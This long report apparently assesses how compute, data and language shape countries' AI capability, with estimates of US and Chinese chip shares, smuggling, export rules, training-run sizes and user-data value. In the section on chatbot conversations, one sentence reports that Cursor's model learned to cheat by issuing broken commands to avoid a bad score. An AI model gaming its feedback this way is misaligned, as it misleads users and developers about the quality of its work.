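In the earlier example, cutting compute by 90% raised the loss by 0.032. The same shortage of text could therefore do little harm, or more harm than that cut in compute. The highest figure is probably too high for a careful developer, because Chai and Xiong trained without weight decay.

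None of the three is reliable at this scale. Qin's team fitted its law to its two smallest model sizes and used it to predict the loss of models up to 20 times larger. The typical error was about 8% of the loss. For a frontier model with a loss of 1.88, an 8% error would be 0.15, more than twice the model's reducible loss.

Chai and Xiong found that a token in its second pass was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 of a fresh one at every budget they tested. Because this value varied so little, a forecaster can count a country's usable text twice with some confidence. Counting it four times is reasonable for models with a few billion parameters but optimistic for frontier models, and no experiment so far justifies using the ceiling of 16.4 for frontier models.

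## How much AI compute does each country have?

Estimates of China's share of the world's AI compute range from 5% to 18%, mostly because analysts chose to count different things.

### Three ways of counting

Epoch AI has published counts by location, by owner and by destination:

| What the count measures | United States | China | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where large clusters stand | about 75% | 15% | May 2025 |
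| Who owns the chips | over 70% (five companies alone) | just over 5% | end of 2025 |
| Where chips end up, by customs and production records | 72% | about 10% | since 2022 |

Epoch AI counted compute by location by listing large clusters of AI chips from news reports and company announcements, then estimating each one's performance from its chips or its power supply. This count is useful for estimating what anyone could train in a given country. But the list covered only an estimated 10–20% of the world's total performance in March 2025, so the countries' shares are right only if the missing clusters are distributed across countries like the listed ones. Chinese operators disclose little, and Federal Reserve staff (2026), who used Epoch AI's data, treated the Chinese figures as lower bounds.

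The ownership count, described in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), converts chipmakers' revenue into numbers of chips, then divides the chips among buyers using company disclosures and outside estimates. Google alone owns the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, a quarter of the world total and several times what all Chinese companies own together. However, owners often don't use their chips themselves or keep them in their home country. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns rented chips to the cloud company, so OpenAI and Anthropic are listed as owning almost none, and a Microsoft data centre in Europe counts as American. The Chinese figure covers chips from Nvidia, AMD and Huawei, but not smuggled chips, chips rented abroad or chips from smaller Chinese chipmakers.

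The newest count, from October 2026, uses trade data. Nearly all advanced AI chips go through Taiwan for packaging, so customs records show where most of them go next. Epoch AI adds the chips China makes itself, and its *Geopolitics of AI* gives the shares since 2022. The American share is still rising and reached 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026 (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*). China's share is 18% by number of chips but about 10% by computing power, because its chips are weaker.

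Customs records can fail to show where a chip ends up if it is resold on the way. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) explains that Taiwan records the country it ships to, while China records the country where the goods were made. If a server goes from Taiwan to Malaysia and then to China, Taiwan records an export to Malaysia and China records an import from Taiwan. China reports 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan to China as Taiwan does.

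The ownership and customs figures for China are roughly consistent. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025, so China's 5% share is about 1 million. Adding Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled chips (660,000) and the output of the smaller Chinese chipmakers (about 200,000) raises that share to between 9% and 10%. Counting chips rented abroad would raise it to about 14%.

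### Smuggled and rented chips

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up every source of compute available to Chinese firms, including the ones that official figures miss:

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign chipmakers | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Chinese chipmakers | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
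| Rental abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

In a companion article, ChinaTalk instead estimated how much compute China would need to train and run its models, and also arrived at roughly 2.8 million. The agreement is encouraging, but both articles rely on many guesses, and ChinaTalk is confident in its total only to within an order of magnitude.

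Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a higher figure for smuggling, 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the top of that range, most of China's AI compute would be smuggled. The estimate is a weighted blend of two methods. The first uses indictments and press investigations, which allege the diversion of nearly 300,000. In one case, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI assumed that outsiders detect about a quarter of smuggling, though the true figure could be anywhere from 10% to 80%, and arrived at 530,000. The second method multiplies the number of sellers on China's grey market by their likely sales, which gives 700,000.

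More recent evidence points towards the upper half. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Nanos and colleagues, who sell data on the chip industry, say that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. That would be about 1.4 million H100-equivalents if they provide as much computing power per watt as OpenAI's data centres. Their figure dates from late 2026, so it includes almost a year of smuggling that Epoch AI's doesn't, and it depends partly on private data.

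Rental is the largest item in ChinaTalk's table and the least certain. It seems that Chinese firms can use distant chips for large training runs, although ChinaTalk suggests that communication delays prevent this. Distance hardly matters for training, and Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train models in Southeast Asia already. A forecast of what Chinese firms can develop should therefore include rented chips as long as US rules let those firms rent them.

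### What US export rules now restrict

Those rules changed in November 2026. BIS (2026), the export-control agency of the US Commerce Department, issued a rule meant to stop Chinese firms from getting around the ban on chip shipments by using the chips remotely. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out its main parts:

- Exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or a country under a US arms embargo.
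- Exporters also need a licence to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer belongs to a US-based company.
- Factories abroad have fewer ways to show that a chip they make for a designer without US approval falls outside the controls.

The law firm says the rule took effect on 19 November. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) instead reported a 90-day delay, so a forecaster should check the compliance date of each part of the rule.

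The rule threatens about a third of the compute in ChinaTalk's total. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia has told manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries and that data centres with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips. They also point out that Chinese companies may still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

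Rules on direct sales matter just as much. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, estimates that if the United States exported three million H200 chips to China in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. The H200 has about the same arithmetic speed as the H100, so this sale would roughly double ChinaTalk's total.

### Chips made in China

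Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make about 1.5 million of them in 2026, while Nvidia will make 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also much faster, so its output is equivalent to 23 million H100s, compared with 880,000 for Huawei. That puts Huawei at less than 4% of Nvidia's computing power, and no more than 6% even at the extremes of the estimate. The Johor campus in Malaysia has about two-thirds as much computing power as all the chips Huawei will make in 2026.

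The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor. Huawei has been using up a stockpile of foreign memory, and Chinese factories can't yet replace it. If Huawei has to rely on Chinese memory alone, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Smuggling in ten times as much memory as China produces would raise that share to only about 11%. With that much memory, the bigger constraint would be Huawei's slower chips, because its manufacturer lacks the machines to make denser circuits.

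Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 81,000 H100-equivalents. It dates the opening of each building from satellite images of cooling towers, cranes and parked cars. The estimate is 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. Horinger should reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028.

Even these comparisons may overstate the performance of Huawei's chips. Epoch AI converts a chip into H100-equivalents by dividing its peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, which ignores memory, connections between chips and software. Peak speed is a poor guide to some uses. Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, rates at about 15% of an H100 but is arguably better than the H100 at serving users because of its fast memory. Huawei's problem is mostly software, which makes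 its chips harder to use fully. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years.

Chinese companies can train on Chinese chips if they have to. According to Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, the delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips.

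### Europe, the Gulf, India, Japan and South Korea

If 72% of compute has gone to the United States and 10% to China, all other countries share the remaining 18%. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario project on Europe's future in AI, puts Europe's share at roughly 5%, down from 6–7% in early 2025. That leaves about 13% for the rest of the world, including Malaysia with its enormous campus, so Japan, South Korea, India and the Gulf states probably have at most a few per cent each. Japan, Germany and France have long been among the leaders in scientific supercomputing, but in 2025 Epoch AI described their roles in AI clusters as marginal.

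The large figures quoted for these countries are mostly for planned capacity, in gigawatts of power:

| Place | Announced or projected capacity | Largest project or current position |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | almost 21 GW by 2031 | about 2 GW by the end of 2026, mostly in the Nordic countries |
| United Arab Emirates | 5 GW | one campus in Abu Dhabi, planned for 2030 |
| India | 5 GW | a 3 GW project, and two of 1 GW |
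| South Korea | 4 GW | a 3 GW site in the south-west, planned for 2028 |
| Saudi Arabia | 3.5 GW | a 1.5 GW campus at Neom, planned for about 2031 |
| Japan | several sites of hundreds of megawatts | |

Epoch AI very roughly estimates that the completed Abu Dhabi campus would hold 20 million H100-equivalents, as many as chipmakers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025. But its first phase is only 1 gigawatt, and the Emirati company G42 will operate the campus with several American companies. If the American companies own the chips, a count by owner will list most of the chips as American. The November rule also restored the US licence requirement for several groups of countries, including the Gulf states.

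Forecasters should give less weight to announced projects that are further from completion. India's Reliance Industries plans a 1-gigawatt site at Jamnagar for 2027, which Epoch AI estimates would hold about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. That would be more than Huawei's output for 2026, but Epoch AI inferred the number of chips from the planned power supply.

### Why a national total isn't training compute

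No country trains one model on all its chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates what the five largest American developers were using in December 2025:

| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
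| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

Together they used about 6.1 million, less than half of the world's working total. Much of the rest runs other systems, such as those that choose posts and advertisements at Meta and Google.

AI developers use only part of their compute to train the models they release. In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its compute to serve users and half for research and training. Most of the research and training half goes to experiments, synthetic data and models that the company never releases. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that the final runs behind released models took 9.6% of OpenAI's research and training spending in 2024. The share was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they went public. A company behind the frontier might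 need fewer experiments because it can copy what worked, but three companies are too few to tell.

### From a national total to the largest training run

These shares are enough for a rough calculation:

largest run = H × s₁ × s₂ × s₃ × s₄ × s₅ × peak speed × utilisation × seconds in a year

H is the national total in H100-equivalents, and the other terms are as follows:

- s₁ is the share of chips already running. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world's working total at 16 million of the 20 million sold if installation takes three months, or 80%. With a six-month delay it would be 60%.
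- s₂ is the leading developer's share of the running chips, about 15% for OpenAI in the United States.
- s₃ is the share that the developer uses for research and training, about 50%.
- s₄ is the share of research and training that goes to final runs, roughly 10% to 23%.
- s₅ is the largest run's share of a year's final runs. At MiniMax, one video model took about 40%.
- Peak speed is 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second for an H100 at the 16-bit precision common in training.
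- Utilisation is how much of that speed a real run achieves, which Denain and Wu put at 15–35% for pretraining.

The table applies the method to chips available at the end of 2025, with utilisation at 25%. For the United States it uses 72% of the world total, and for China it uses ChinaTalk's total, which includes rented chips.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| National total | 14.4 million | 2.8 million |
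| Running (80%) | 11.5 million | 2.2 million |
| Leading developer (15%) | 1.7 million | 340,000 |
| Research and training (50%) | 860,000 | 170,000 |
| Final runs (10% and 15%) | 86,000 | 25,000 |
| Largest run (40%) | 35,000 | 10,000 |
| Operations in a year | 2.7 × 10^26 | 8 × 10^25 |

The national totals differ by a factor of five, but the American run is only 3.4 times as large as the Chinese one because the calculation assumes that the Chinese developer uses a smaller share of its compute for experiments. The weakest assumption is that China's leading developer controls as large a share of its country's chips as OpenAI does. Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that American laboratories have 10 to 100 times as much compute as Chinese ones, according to eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*. If the leading Chinese developer has only 5%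 of the national total, its largest run falls to 2.6 × 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure, and the expected lag grows.

Spending data can be used to check compute estimates for individual firms. In one year, MiniMax spent $141 million on compute for research and training, including about $32 million (22.6%) on final runs. At $2.25 per chip-hour, the middle of Denain and Wu's price range, that buys 14 million chip-hours, or about 1.3 × 10^25 operations across all its final runs. MiniMax is clearly not the national leader that the table describes. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in one year as MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

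This estimate is for a likely training run rather than the largest possible one. If Huawei gave one developer the whole Horinger site, that developer could run 8 × 10^25 operations in about 45 days at 25% utilisation. At 15%, which is perhaps more realistic for Huawei chips, it would take about 76 days. A government that wanted a single large model could therefore exceed the estimate several times over.

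In a small country, s₂ could be anywhere from zero to nearly one, because foreign companies might use all the chips or a single national developer might use most of them. A national developer could also rent chips abroad, so its own contracts are a better starting point for estimating its compute than the national total.

### Projections to 2031

Europe 2031 forecasts that the world's AI compute will grow from about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to around 370 in 2031. In its default scenario, the United States has a little under 70% of the 2031 total, China 15%, Europe just over 5% and everyone else 11%. The forecast assumes that shortages of chipmaking machines slow yearly growth from 2.2-fold to 1.25-fold, that companies build most of the European projects they have announced, and that European policy stays as ambitious as it is now. If Europe made a much greater effort, its share could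 reach 15%, with most of the gain coming from the United States' share.

Measuring in gigawatts overstates China's share of AI compute, because Chinese chips do less computing with the same electricity. China's current share is about 11.5% in gigawatts but 5% in H100-equivalents. If its chips stay as far behind everyone else's in efficiency, 15% of the gigawatts in 2031 would be about 7% of the computing power. The 11% for the rest of the world is also a guess about projects still to come. It amounts to about 41 gigawatts, while the large announcements that Europe 2031 lists for six countries total only 24 gigawatts.

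Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, instead compares the compute installed in the United States with everything available to Chinese firms, including chips they use remotely. Its scenarios depend on US policy and on how quickly China expands chip production:

| US policy | American lead in 2027 | 2030, if Chinese production grows quickly | 2030, if it grows slowly |
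|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese firms may rent from large American cloud companies | 7× | 3× | 5× |
| Strict controls on rental, smuggling and H200 sales | 12× | 5× | 17× |

Rhodium thinks a path between the two policies is most likely. Europe 2031's shares imply that the United States has 4.6 times as much compute as China in gigawatts, or about 11 times as much in H100-equivalents after the same efficiency adjustment, which is within Rhodium's range for strict controls. Epoch AI's analysis of Huawei's memory shortage supports the slow-growth column, at least until 2028. The Federal Reserve also expects the United States to keep its lead through 2030, but its chart of planned clusters omits China because little is known about Chinese plans.

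A country would still have to build very quickly to keep its share of the world's AI compute. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. By Europe 2031's figures, a country with 1% of the world's capacity would have to expand from 0.3 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to 3.7 gigawatts in 2031 to stay at 1%.

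## Does a larger population give a country better training data?

The number of AI chips in a country has little to do with its population, but the amount of data may depend on it, because people produce data. The best-known version of this argument is in *AI Superpowers* (2018) by Kai-Fu Lee, a computer scientist and venture capitalist who had worked at Google. Lee wrote that if data was the new oil, then China was the new Saudi Arabia (quoted in a later profile in The Wire China). *How China's Rise as AI Superpower Could Reshape the World* (Chandler, 2018) reports that the book predicted China would overtake the United States in AI within a decade.

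The strongest version of the argument doesn't depend on China having better scientists. Asia House reported that Lee told a conference in Singapore that the United States had 11 times as many researchers, but that he thought large amounts of data mattered more. His reason, according to Fortune (2018), was that AI had moved from an age of discovery to an age of implementation, in which whoever applied known methods fastest and best would win. China had 1.4 billion people who used their phones for much of their shopping, payments and travel. In an interview with the business magazine CBBC Focus, Lee estimated that Tencent and Alibaba had over a hundred times as much mobile-payment data as PayPal. He also said that companies and the state could collect data in China that was hard to gather in the West, though he expected a Chinese privacy law eventually.

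The argument needs four premises:

1. A country with more people has more users whose activity its companies can record.
2. Weaker privacy rules let those companies record more about each user.
3. Companies in other countries can't get data that is just as useful.
4. AI systems trained on more of this data work better.

Recent results don't fit Lee's conclusion well. India has more people than China but no model on Microsoft's 2025 list of the world's top 200, while Israel, with about 10 million people, has at least one. So a large population isn't enough to produce a top model, and a small one doesn't prevent it. Lee could still be right, since India also has far fewer chips than China.

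### Users, not residents

Matt Sheehan replied in detail to this kind of argument in MacroPolo's *Much Ado About Data* (2019), starting with the number of users. WeChat, China's leading messaging app, had 1.1 billion users, nearly all of them Chinese. Facebook had 2.3 billion, about seven times the population of the United States. Chinese companies could grow faster at home, but American companies could eventually reach more users because they drew most of theirs from abroad.

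The first premise is therefore true of a company's home market but not of its total number of users, which can also change quickly. Sheehan pointed out that Chinese-owned TikTok was already winning users abroad and could give its owner more data, and more varied data, than the Chinese market alone.

Quantity was only one of the five dimensions that Sheehan compared. South China Morning Post's *Think China’s data is an unbeatable AI advantage?* lists his verdicts:

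| Dimension | What it measures | Advantage | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Number of users | Tied | China has more users at home, American companies have more abroad |
| Depth | How much of each user's behaviour a company records | China | Phones handle payments, meals, bicycle hire and appointments |
| Quality | Accuracy, and storage in a form software can read | United States | More reliable records, digitised earlier |
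| Diversity | Variety of people and situations | United States | A varied population and users around the world |
| Access | Ability to get data from public spaces | China | Cities share camera and traffic data with companies |

Sheehan called these verdicts relatively subjective, and he didn't measure any of the dimensions. The dimensions are still more useful than a population count, because each matters for different products. Deep records of a person's purchases help predict what that person will buy next, but they won't teach a model to write software. A billion Chinese faces are excellent data for training a system to recognise Chinese faces, but Sheehan expected such a system to struggle in Ethiopia or Norway.

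Loose privacy rules help with depth and access, so Lee's second premise holds up fairly well. Even there, Sheehan found that China's abilities often fell short of their reputation. Many surveillance cameras had no AI, and cities often couldn't store their footage properly or combine it with other data. Samm Sacks, a specialist in Chinese technology policy whom the newspaper quotes, worried that opponents of privacy laws could use the argument in Washington.

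### More data of what kind?

The fourth premise, that more data makes better AI, is roughly consistent with scaling laws, but the benefit depends heavily on compute. If a country with four times as many people supplied its developers with four times as much equally good text, a compute-optimal model trained on all of it would have a reducible loss about 40% lower under the Chinchilla law with the corrected constants. But the model would also be over four times as large, so training it would take about 17 times the compute, and a developer with no additional chips would get little from the extra text.

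The law also applies only to data of the kind that a model is learning from. Jason Matheny, then director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, objected that data isn't "a general-purpose resource", in remarks that CSET reproduces. Street video doesn't improve a chatbot's legal advice, however much of it there is. Whether Lee's third premise holds also depends on the kind of data:

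| Kind of data | Who can collect it | What a large home population adds |
|---|---|---|
| Public web text | Developers in any country | Very little |
| Chatbot conversations | The company that runs the chatbot, wherever its users live | A larger home market, if people there choose the local product |
| Faces and street video | Companies with access to local cameras | More faces, but only where there are cameras |
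| Driving | Companies whose cars are on the roads | More traffic to record, mostly useful for similar roads |
| Health records | Hospitals, insurers and whoever they share records with | More cases of rare diseases |
| Factory and robot data | Companies with access to workplaces, or money to pay people to record their work | More workplaces and workers |

Population matters least for public web text, the most important kind of training data for general-purpose language models. A developer in Paris or Seoul can download the same pages as one in Beijing. A country's population affects how much text exists in its language, but foreign developers can download that text too.

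Lee wrote before chatbots made language models central to the field, when the important data seemed to be payment records, shopping histories and faces. The economist Stephen Roach argued in Project Syndicate in 2023 that language models had undermined China's assumption that plentiful data and weak privacy protection gave it an advantage, because the models benefit from a free flow of ideas. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Weakest Link* still uses the older argument, weighing American companies' worldwide platforms against China's permissive laws and surveillance systems.

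### What are chatbot conversations worth?

Conversations with chatbots are a newer kind of user data, and other developers can't download most of them. A user who replies "that's wrong, the function crashes" has told the company something that wasn't in the model's training text.

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter et al., 2026) trained four small models on 14,000 real conversations. The method uses the user's next message to identify which words in the chatbot's previous answer seem less likely in light of that message, then trains the model to use those words less in that situation. After training, an AI judge preferred answers from the largest of the four, Qwen3-8B, to a reference model's 51.9% of the time, up from 49.3%. Its score for following precise instructions rose from 83.9% to 85.0%. No model's score on a test of knowledge and reasoning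 changed by as much as one point.

So the conversations mostly taught the models to give people what they had asked for. But the experiment was very small. ChatGPT has 73 million daily users in India alone, and if each has one conversation a day, they produce 14,000 about every 17 seconds. The results can't show how much a company could gain from billions of conversations.

The experiment also shows how easily this data can cross borders once someone publishes it. Researchers in Switzerland and the United States used public records of conversations with OpenAI's models to improve models from China's Alibaba.

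Researchers disagree about how useful such feedback is. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found that using the content of users' complaints helped on short, simple questions but not on longer, more complex ones. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, attribute such mixed results to the way researchers measure improvement. They asked models to revise faulty answers with and without the user's comment. On real conversations, including the comment raised the share of problems fixed from 70% to 89% for a large model and from 26% to 53% for a small one. But when only the revision made using the comment had fixed the problem, an AI judge preferred that revision just 34% of the time for the large model and 54% for the small one.

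That is a good reason to distrust earlier negative results that relied on AI judges, but it doesn't show that feedback is valuable for training. The models were given the user's complaint when they revised their answers, not retrained on it. The fix rates also come from an AI judge, which agreed only weakly with a human check on the real conversations. About half of the feedback reflected individual users' preferences, such as wanting a vegan recipe, and the team set it aside because it shouldn't change the answer for everyone.

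Personal preferences are useful instead for adapting AI to each person. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) describes a training method that uses each person's long-term history and brings clear gains when measured user by user. These gains help a company keep its customers, but they don't necessarily make its model better at anything a new customer wants.

Commercial results are also modest so far. The company behind the coding tool Cursor trains its model on users' reactions, because a user is much harder to simulate than a computer, and can produce a new version every five hours. According to a summary on daily.dev, users kept the model's edits 2.28% more often and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. The model also learned to cheat, for instance by issuing broken commands to avoid a bad score.

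Search engines have used this kind of data for much longer. Klein and his co-authors kept a search algorithm fixed and varied only the amount of user data. More data helped mainly with rare queries, which made up 74% of the traffic they studied. They concluded that a small search engine could match Google's quality if it had Google's past data. *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2025) estimates that giving Microsoft Google's data on searches and clicks might do little to change market shares. The two results are compatible because many people stay with a search engine out of habit even when another is as good. Klein's result is the relevant one for forecasting capability, and it suggests that a large user base helps most with unusual requests.

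### Free subscriptions in India

In late 2025, three American companies began giving Indians free access to AI services that cost money elsewhere. Perplexity and Google worked through mobile operators, as the BBC's *Why tech giants are offering premium AI tools to millions of Indians* describes. Khaleej Times' *With freebies, OpenAI, Google vie for Indian users and training data* (2025), a Reuters story, gives the details:

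| Company | Offer | Daily users in India, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT Go free to everyone for a year | 73 million, over twice the American figure |
| Google | A $400 subscription free for 18 months to 500 million Reliance Jio customers | 17 million, against 3 million in the United States |
| Perplexity | A $200-a-year subscription free for a year to Airtel customers | Over a third of its worldwide total, up from 7% a year earlier |

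Five analysts told Reuters that the companies would gain valuable training data, especially conversations that mix languages and dialects in ways existing data rarely covers. OpenAI's India executive had described its offer as a way to make its tools more accessible, and none of the three companies answered Reuters' questions. The offers don't prove that the data is worth the price, because winning customers before a rival does would be enough reason to make them. Users can also refuse to let companies train on their conversations, as one student in Hyderabad told Reuters he had done.

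But the offers do show that companies in California benefit from India's population of 1.4 billion, because they collect their Indian users' conversations. An Indian developer gets such data only if it wins users of its own, or if the government finds a way to make foreign companies share theirs.

### Police cameras and facial recognition

The best evidence for Lee's side concerns police data, which foreign companies can't easily get. *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2022) studies Chinese companies that sell facial-recognition software to the police. The companies need access to police data to do the work, and can then use the data, or an algorithm trained on it, in products for shops and other private customers. One police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system able to store and analyse at least 30 million facial images.

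Beraja and colleagues identified 7,837 facial-recognition companies and matched them with nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and with official registrations of new software. A police contract brings money, prestige and political connections as well as data, so they compared two groups of companies that had all won one. They classed a contract as data-rich if the local area had more surveillance cameras per person than the median, and as data-scarce if it had fewer. They then compared how much each group's output changed after the first contract.

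| Extra software products after three years, data-rich against data-scarce | Number | Increase over earlier output |
|---|---|---|
| For commercial customers | 1.9 | 20.2% |
| For government | 2.9 | 51.9% |

The commercial figure has a standard error of 0.55, so the true effect could plausibly be between about 0.8 and 2.9 products. In Harvard Magazine's *Authoritarian Regimes’ AI Innovation Advantage* (2022), David Yang attributes the effect to "algorithm spillover", meaning that engineers can use the same algorithm for both kinds of customer.

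The causal claim is fairly convincing. The two groups' output had followed similar trends before the contracts. The result held after controlling for each company's age, funding and past output, the value of the contract and the wealth of the area. It also held without contracts from Beijing and Shanghai, and without contracts from a company's home province, where political connections would be strongest.

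Even so, the additional data was probably not the main benefit of a police contract. The team estimates that companies with data-scarce contracts also released about 5.8 more commercial products over the three years, three times the extra gain from having a data-rich contract instead. Some of the 5.8-product gain may also come from data, since even a police department with few cameras has some footage.

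The study is weaker evidence about population size than people sometimes assume. Beraja's team classified contracts as data-rich by the number of cameras per person, so a small country with many cameras could in principle get the same effect, though counting total cameras gave similar results. The team compared companies within China, so the results can't show how much of China's lead in facial recognition came from data. They also counted products without measuring their accuracy, and inferred access to data from the number of cameras because they couldn't observe which files a company received.

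The study also does not show that the same data would help general-purpose models. A facial-recognition system needs many images of the same faces from different angles, and in China the police had far more of these than anyone else. A language model learns mostly from text and code, which are available from many other sources. A forecaster could therefore reasonably expect government data to improve a country's surveillance software but not its language models' scores on the ECI.

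### Health records and other public data

Beraja and colleagues suggest that the same mechanism could work with health and satellite data, and *Has Access to Government Data Given China’s AI Firms an Innovation Edge?*, a summary from Stanford's SCCEI, adds education and basic science. A large population should help most with health data. A disease that affects one person in 100,000 has about 14,000 patients in China and 100 in Israel, and a developer can't train a model to recognise it from a handful of scans.

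Those patients help only if hospitals have recorded their cases digitally, in a consistent format, and if a developer can combine the records. In 2019, Sheehan judged that American hospitals were far ahead of Chinese ones in this respect, though the Chinese government was investing heavily to catch up. A small country with one good national records system could have more usable data than a large country with thousands of incompatible ones.

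Public records may become more valuable as developers use up the open web. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argues that leading developers have already used much of the easily available data and that the United States should use trade policy to secure high-quality datasets abroad. If the United States does this, a country's data may help foreign developers more than its own.

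### Do more workers and factories produce better robots?

Robots need data about movement and touch, and there is no equivalent of the web to copy it from. China looks well placed to collect it. MERICS's *Embodied AI* reports that Chinese factories installed more industrial robots over five years than the rest of the world combined, and that China made about 90% of the world's humanoid robots in 2025.

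Those figures are weaker evidence about training data than they seem. Most industrial robots stay in one place and repeat one task, so a million of them may produce little data that a general-purpose robot could learn from. The 90% share amounts to only 12,800 humanoids, many of which went to laboratories and training centres. MERICS also notes that companies find it hard to share data because their robots and software differ so much.

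China has responded by paying people to produce data. According to SiliconANGLE's *China is employing armies of human ‘cyber laborers’ to train humanoid robots* (2026), local governments have set up dozens of centres where workers in virtual-reality headsets and exoskeletons demonstrate movements. Yicai Global's *Over 100 Androids Train for Precision Tasks* reports that one centre in Beijing collected nearly 20,000 hours of data in under six months and is aiming for a million. The Standard's *China’s embodied AI boom fuels demand for human-collected training data* describes other workers who need no robot and are paid about 20 yuan ($2.80) an hour to wear sensors while doing ordinary tasks in factories, supermarkets and homes.

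Recordings of people do seem to help robots. At Nvidia and two American universities, Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *EgoScale*, trained a model on up to 20,854 hours of video from cameras that people wore on their heads, then taught it five tasks that need skilled fingers, such as unscrewing bottle caps. With 1,000 hours of video, the robot's average score for completing the tasks was 0.30 out of 1. With 20,000 hours, it was 0.71. The model's error in predicting hand movements followed a very regular curve:

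L = 0.024 − 0.003 × ln(D)

Zheng and colleagues define D as the number of hours, but the formula would then give an impossible negative error above about 3,000 hours, so D is presumably in thousands of hours. In either unit, each doubling of the data lowers the error by about 0.002. The predicted error would reach zero at about three million hours, so the actual trend must flatten before then.

*GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026) reports a similar trend up to 7,831 hours, with the robot data and the number of training steps held fixed. *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) cites an earlier project that used up to a million hours, and another in which recordings of people sometimes worked better than equally long recordings of robots. If that holds generally, owning most of the world's robots is less of an advantage than it appears.

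Collecting this much data doesn't require a large population either. In a year of 2,000 working hours, ten or eleven people could record as many hours as EgoScale used, for about $60,000 at the Chinese rate. A million hours would take 500 people a year and cost about $2.8 million in wages, before equipment and processing. Even at ten times the wage, the bill would be well below the $141 million MiniMax spent on compute for research and training in one year.

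Varied recordings are harder to buy than more hours of similar ones. Zheng's team cites research in which robots handled new situations better as the training data covered more places and objects, while further demonstrations of the same thing soon stopped helping. EgoScale's own videos covered 9,869 scenes and 43,237 objects, from flower shops to electronics repair. China's range of industries gives it an advantage here, while a small country that makes only a few things would have to record abroad or buy recordings.

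## How much does a country's language matter?

The amount of text in a language depends only loosely on how many people speak it. The table shows each language's share of pages in the March 2026 crawl from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that developers widely use for training. The shares are as listed in *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), a test of how well models handle 30 languages.

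| Language | Speakers | Share of pages | Pages per speaker (English = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1,500 million | 41% | 1 |
| Chinese | 1,100 million | 5.0% | 0.17 |
| Tamil | 85 million | 0.049% | 0.02 |
| Icelandic | 0.37 million | 0.038% | 3.8 |
| Kinyarwanda | 13 million | 0.003% | 0.008 |

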